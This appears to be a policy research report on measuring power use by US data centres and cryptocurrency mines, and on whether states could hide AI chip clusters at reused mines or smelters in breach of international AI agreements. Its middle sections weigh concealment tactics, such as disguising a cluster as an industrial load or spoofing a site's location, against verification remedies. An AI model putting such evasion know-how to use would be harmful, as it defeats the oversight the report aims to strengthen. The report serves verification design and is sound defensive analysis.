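The local utility knows how much electricity each site takes from the grid. Regional grid operators also know what developers say they want to build. The Congressional Research Service reports that in December 2025, data centres made up about 73% of the large-load capacity developers had requested from ERCOT, and mines made up 9%.

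Federal regulators have approved a rule that makes utilities in PJM, the grid covering much of the eastern United States, list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

Utility records can still miss power that a site generates for itself. New York's May 2025 draft report on cryptocurrency mining drew on public information about 11 operators, which together use about 7.7 million MWh a year. Generators at the mines supply about a fifth of that.

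National data on mining are even less complete. In early 2024, EIA identified 137 mines from company reports, news articles, internet searches and miners' replies to members of Congress. It found the maximum power of 101 of them, which totalled 10,275 MW. It had both location and capacity for only 52, so its map left out the other 85. EIA estimated that American bitcoin miners used between 25 and 91 million MWh of electricity in 2023.

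EIA tried to replace these estimates with a mandatory monthly survey, to run from February to July 2024. It used an emergency procedure that let it start before the usual public consultation. Mining companies challenged the survey in court, and EIA withdrew it on 1 March 2024 as part of its negotiations with them. By April 2026 the agency had not tried again.

In March 2026, EIA began three pilot surveys of data centres, in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area. It identified 196 companies with data centres in those areas and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one. The companies did not have to answer, because the clearance EIA used for the pilots allows only voluntary surveys.

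Voluntary surveys can go unanswered by most companies. *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reports that when a Texas state agency asked data centre companies how much water they used, fewer than a third replied. In April 2026, the EIA said it planned to develop a mandatory survey, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026).

On 27 November, EIA proposed an annual survey of every US data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computers. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses a year and wants to start in 2027. The public can comment until 26 January. The notice doesn't state whether companies will have to answer.

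The survey may not cover mines. According to 商傳媒, the proposed definition covers buildings or separate areas that house servers, storage and network equipment, along with their cooling and backup power. Mining machines don't clearly fit that description. If EIA leaves mines out, a mine that is being converted might enter the survey only when its first AI hall opens.

EIA would also publish only combined totals, so outsiders could not look up a particular site. Even officials who could see individual answers could not run the hourly price test on annual consumption figures. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley had asked in March for mandatory reports that included hourly and peak consumption, according to Warren's office.

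Congress has passed one bill that could produce more data, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The House approved it by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December 2026 (Boudreaux, 2026, *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk*), and it has gone to President Trump for his signature (White House, 2026, *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades*).

The *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a Senate draft by Capito, Lee and colleagues (2026), mostly concerns permits and power lines, but one section covers collecting data about "computational load entities". That term could well include mines, which would make the data more useful for tracking converted sites than another survey of data centres alone. 商傳媒 reports that the Act would make EIA add computing sites to Form 861, its existing annual survey of the power industry. Utilities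 fill in that form, so EIA would depend less on the sites' owners for data.

Two other bills deal with reporting more directly. The Clean Cloud Act would have the Environmental Protection Agency and EIA collect information from mines, data centres and the companies that supply their electricity. It was still in committee in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The Data Center Transparency Act would require EIA to report on data centres' electricity use. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.

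## Could an undeclared AI cluster go unnoticed at an existing heavy user of power?

A few thousand AI chips could probably go unnoticed at an old cryptocurrency mine or smelter. A state might also be able to hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents at such a site, though the upper end of that range would be difficult. Reusing a site avoids the need for a new power line, which could reveal the cluster, but buying the chips and hiring people to install them could still expose it. The evidence is indirect and comes from proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements and from two older cases, illegal bitcoin mining in China and the Soviet nuclear programme.

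### The argument

The case for worrying about reused sites has four steps:

1. Governments that agree to limit AI would have to find large clusters of AI chips.
2. New construction and new power demand are the main outward signs of such a cluster.
3. A reused site shows less of both.
4. Reuse therefore makes clusters harder to find.

How much this matters depends on what an agreement forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the computing that went into R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. By the paper's figures, 10,000 H100 chips could perform that many operations in just over a day. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that set such limits, and the loosest allow 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times as many.

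The table applies both limits to clusters of different sizes, assuming 1.3 kW per chip and the usual 0.7 ratio of IT to utility capacity. It compares the results with a connection the size of Hawesville's.

| H100s | Grid power needed | Share of a 482 MW connection | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 MW | 0.4% | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 19 MW | 4% | 1.2 days | 3 years |
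| 100,000 | 186 MW | 39% | 3 hours | 4 months |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would be a serious violation of the strict limit. Under the loose limit, inspectors could mostly ignore clusters much smaller than 100,000 chips, unless several sites worked together.

### Would an agreement depend on finding clusters?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: monitoring the sites that governments know about, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips elsewhere. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, few could reach a hidden site. Governments would then mainly be searching for chips sold before the agreement began.

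One count of 20.2 million AI chips has no named owner for about 4.5 million of them. It lists 1.12 million of these under China and 3.36 million under a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The researchers expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest possible hidden cluster.

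A million H100s would need about 1,860 MW from the grid, almost four times the capacity of Hawesville's connection. Using all of that connection would take about 260,000 H100s, roughly a quarter of the missing million, while a cluster of 10,000 would take 1% of them. The limited supply of untraced chips therefore makes a very large hidden cluster unlikely, but it hardly constrains a smaller one.

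### Are construction and power demand the main signs?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rates methods for checking on another country's AI clusters. It rates satellite and aerial images as very useful for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful at 1,000, where it gives power monitoring no role. It rates tracking the chip supply chain and encouraging whistleblowers as very useful at every size down to 16 chips.

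Scher and Thiergart go further and argue that governments should concentrate on tracking chips instead of looking for data centres. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, which they think is too little to reveal the site. They expect that a determined state could hide such a cluster if it had the chips. They also expect developers to get better at training one model across several sites, so an observer can't dismiss a cluster just because it is small.

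Reusing a mine does little to hide a cluster of fewer than roughly 10,000 H100s, because even a new site that small might attract no attention. It also does little to hide a cluster of more than roughly 100,000, which won't fit into an old mine's halls without major construction. The argument that reuse helps hide a cluster is strongest between those sizes, because a cluster on empty land would need a noticeable new power supply, while many mines already have a large enough one.

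### How much less does a reused site show?

A rebuild still involves months of visible construction, but a small conversion may have few visible signs other than new cooling equipment. Riot's first AI hall at Rockdale is a small conversion, yet it has enough power for about 19,000 H100s. Riot announced the project, but a private owner might not disclose a similar one.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. That threshold may be too low for conversions, because cooling equipment stands out less at a smelter or a water-cooled mine. A fair test of detection would use images of working mines and factories, some with AI chips inside and some without.

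Observers also have less time to notice a conversion. The fastest conversions had AI chips running within three to six months, so an analyst who checks a site once or twice a year could miss the change.

Heavy users of power are already known, which is a disadvantage for an owner who wants to reuse such a site without attracting attention. An investigator can list smelters and large mines and compare each site with older images of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly turned it into a data centre. It would also have them investigate desalination plants and other sites with unusually high power consumption within ten days of an agreement taking effect.

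That is manageable in the United States, which has only four working smelters, though even there the government's list of cryptocurrency mines is incomplete.

### If nobody is hiding the site

Most AI clusters that outsiders don't know about are probably not being hidden. Epoch AI's catalogue, for example, concentrates on large data centres, so a smaller site can be missing from it. A private company that converts a mine has no particular reason to tell anyone except its utility, its lenders and the local building department.

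An agreement requiring owners to declare their clusters would change that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would make every owner of more than 16 H100-equivalents report them to the national authorities, who could check the reports against sales records. If an owner at an old mine didn't report the chips, the authorities could still question the owner's suppliers, employees and utility.

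In a country whose government wants the rules to work, hiding an AI cluster at an existing cryptocurrency mine or industrial site mostly delays its discovery. The delay could matter if the limits are strict, because a cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed them quickly. A government could shorten the delay by first checking the large mines and smelters on utilities' customer lists.

### If a state is hiding the site

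A state that wants to break an agreement can withhold several of these sources by refusing to share utility records, closing its airspace to foreign aircraft and turning inspectors away. It can't stop satellites from passing overhead, but satellite images are least useful for distinguishing one heavy user of power from another. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a state could present a data centre as some other high-energy facility, such as a power plant.

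Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. By the power figures above, such clusters would draw about 19-186 MW from the grid. Many mines and smelters draw that much in normal operation.

The paper acknowledges that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, so smaller sites may be detectable too, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public research suggests. It describes deliberate concealment as under-investigated, with a wide range of possibilities. It leaves out legal and commercial obstacles to inspection and doesn't work out how the United States and China would check on each other.

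Researchers also disagree about whether foreign states could use electricity data. Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring among the methods that need no consent, because an intelligence agency might obtain grid data by espionage or take its own measurements. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that it requires the utility's cooperation. Both may be right about different kinds of data. An agency might learn roughly how much power reaches a site, but it would find it much harder to get the detailed readings that could distinguish AI training from a steady industrial load.

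### Why researchers disagree about power lines

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* presents power lines as a promising way to detect very large AI clusters. Such clusters need power lines, which anyone can see in public satellite images, as they can at smelters. Koopmanschap and Barten reply, in effect, that a large load doesn't show what the power is for.

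These claims are compatible. A power line shows that a site can draw hundreds of megawatts, which is informative if the site is an empty field but not if it is a smelter already known to use that much power. The treaty proposal seems to reflect this, since it would send inspectors into smelters rather than rely on the images.

The disagreement is over how much a search could achieve. Under the proposal, authorities would start monitoring all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden clusters is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the limits get lower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

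Scher and Thiergart expect the limits to fall because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. They cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that pace, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

The schedule looks plausible for countries that allow inspections, since the largest clusters are few and mostly well known, but much too fast for countries that don't. If efficiency keeps improving, old cryptocurrency mines will become a smaller part of the problem, because a dangerous cluster could fit into an ordinary commercial building with an ordinary power supply.

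### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is a rough test of whether large electrical loads can keep running while the authorities look for them. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), China's reported share of world mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, jumped to 22.29% in September, and was still 21.11% in January 2022. The Congressional Research Service gives about the same share for December 2021.

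The Cambridge figures come from mining pools, which record where their members appear to connect from. Miners can disguise that location. For example, the figures show 3.06% of world mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, although the centre knows of no meaningful mining in either country.

The centre doubts that miners could have found or built so many new sites in China within a month. It thinks many probably never stopped, and at first made their machines appear to be abroad. The best public data therefore showed zero for two months while the industry was probably still running.

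Chinese mining was a large industry in January 2022, when the centre's figures imply that miners there had about 40 EH/s. With machines that used between 26 and 98 joules per terahash, they would have needed roughly 1,000 to 3,900 MW. The low end is the combined demand of two sites the size of Hawesville.

But this doesn't show that a single large site could escape notice. The centre reports that many of the underground operations were small and scattered. Their operators were hiding from their own government, and some local officials may not have looked hard for them. A state running a secret AI cluster would not have to hide it from its own utility, but it would have to hide it from foreign intelligence agencies, which had little reason to look for illegal bitcoin mines.

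Outsiders could estimate the total only because miners had to connect to a pool to share in the income. The operator of an AI cluster has no such reason to report its work to anyone, so hidden AI computing would probably be harder to measure than the Chinese case suggests.

### The power supply of Soviet enrichment plants

In the 1950s the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) faced a similar problem with Soviet uranium enrichment. A plant's output was proportional to the electricity it used, so analysts who knew its power supply could estimate how much uranium it produced. According to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, the Soviet Union left its nuclear cities off its maps and treated the Urals power network as secret.

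In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt tells how his CIA colleague Charles Reeves worked out that network. In the summer of 1958, Reeves came across a photograph of the Sverdlovsk control room that managed the region's power in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok*. A board on the wall showed power stations, transmission lines and substations, but censors had covered the names and meters.

Reeves had run a similar control room in Boston. He recognised one hydroelectric station because a Soviet trade journal had printed a diagram of its line connections, and from there he identified its neighbours. A British delegation had visited two of the region's power stations and counted five generators in one and eight in the other, and the symbols on the board matched those counts. He filled in the rest from more than a hundred Soviet publications, reports from returned prisoners of war, local photographs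 and pictures taken from balloons.

By April 1959 he had estimated that the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the plant that July, and the pictures showed that his estimate was only about 10% too high.

This is strong evidence that outsiders can measure a secret site's power supply without its host's help. It is weaker evidence that they could find an AI cluster at a smelter, because the CIA already knew or suspected where the atomic sites were. Reeves could also pick those sites out on the board because their substations were much larger than the nearby towns needed. A large substation at a smelter would not stand out in this way, since the smelter needs one anyway. Kamensk, in the same region, had a big power station that mainly supplied an aluminium plant.

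A third atomic site, a closed complex near Nizhnyaya Tura, shows the difficulty even better. Reeves estimated that it used up to 100 MW, but nobody at the agency knew what it did until the U-2 photographs revealed that it made and stored nuclear weapons. In an AI data centre, 100 MW of grid power would support about 54,000 H100s, well inside the range that Koopmanschap and Barten say observers can't rule out.

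Better pictures don't always give a quick answer either. *Mission to Birch Woods*, an account of the U-2 flights, recalls the hope that a good photograph of an enrichment plant would show how much power and cooling water it used. Interpreting one could take specialists months, partly because Soviet engineers had designed their plants differently from American ones. AI data centres are more standardised, so analysts should find them easier to interpret once they know which site to study.

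### What would close the gap?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat finding hidden data centres as a separate problem from checking what known ones are doing. They consider satellite images, inspections of suspect sites and suppliers' documents useful supplements, but would not rely on any of them alone. The table shows what each method could add at a reused site and whether the host country has to agree to it.

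| Remedy | What it could add at a reused site | Does the host state have to consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Shows that chips have gone to a mine or factory, or have disappeared | Not for records kept abroad. Yes for chips it makes itself and for checks on its territory |
| Declared changes of use | Gives warning even when nothing is built | Yes |
| Inspections | Settle whether AI chips are present | Yes |
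| Supplier records | Reveal orders for cooling, switchgear and generators | Only for suppliers on its territory |
| Whistleblowers | Can reveal the site and its purpose | No, but they are safer and easier to reach if it cooperates |
| Foreign intelligence | Can direct attention to one site among many | No |

**Chip tracking** would probably be the most effective way to find undeclared clusters over time, because an old smelter can supply the power for AI but not the chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A handful of governments could therefore track most new chips without asking the country that buys them.

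Tracking can't do much about chips that have already left the factory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Chips could be built to report their location, but Wasil and colleagues note that those in use today lack the necessary features.

A government could address the specific weakness of reused sites by requiring anyone with a large grid connection to declare a change in what the power is for, even if the megawatts stayed the same. The Texas grid operator already asks developers of new sites to report changes in the make-up of their load, though it does so to keep the grid stable.

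New START, a nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, offers a precedent because it let inspectors check that one side had really converted or eliminated a weapon system. A dishonest owner could file a false declaration, but inspectors would have a definite claim to test. Baker and colleagues note that cryptocurrency mining is unusually easy to verify from its output, so owners who claim to be mining should be able to show the bitcoin they have mined.

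**Inspections** are the most reliable way to check a site that is already under suspicion. An AI data centre looks nothing like a smelter inside, and an inspector could tell AI servers from mining machines by checking the equipment. Baker and colleagues count inspections as a supplement because something else has to identify the suspect sites. This limitation matters less for smelters and large mines, since governments can list most of them in advance.

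The treaty proposal would let any member challenge another, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The challenged state would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The complaining state could then ask for an inspection. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run at the strict limit during those five days, but removing the chips, the cooling equipment and all other evidence would probably take longer.

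A state could still refuse an inspection. Others might treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as Baker and colleagues say happens with nuclear inspections. But a refusal would be harder to interpret at a working smelter or military site, because the owner might have real commercial or security reasons to keep inspectors out.

Supplier records could restore some of the warning time lost when an existing site is reused. Generators, switchgear and advanced cooling systems can take 12 to 18 months to arrive, so the orders may exist long before the site changes. The records would be most useful for an ordinary air-cooled mine, which normally has no generators or liquid cooling. They would be less useful for a mine that already has suitable cooling, or in a country that makes the equipment itself.

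Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could combine customs data with financial records to look for unexplained purchases. An obvious first check would be for servers shipped to a company that claims to smelt aluminium.

**Whistleblowers** could expose a secret conversion, because even a quiet one involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three leading AI models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A secret project could use a smaller, more carefully chosen team, and AI may reduce the number of engineers it needs.

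A foreign government can offer informants protection or money without the host state's permission. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 American case in which three whistleblowers received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. A formal programme could do more if the host state let outside inspectors meet employees regularly, but a state hiding a cluster would be the least likely to allow this.

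The CIA also depended on people. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* uses the trail of German scientists who had gone to work for the Soviet Union to help explain its early atomic programme. American analysts could not have understood the later aerial photographs of the enrichment plants without what those scientists knew. An informant at a converted smelter could be just as valuable, because satellites and power data may show only a smelter that still uses a lot of electricity.
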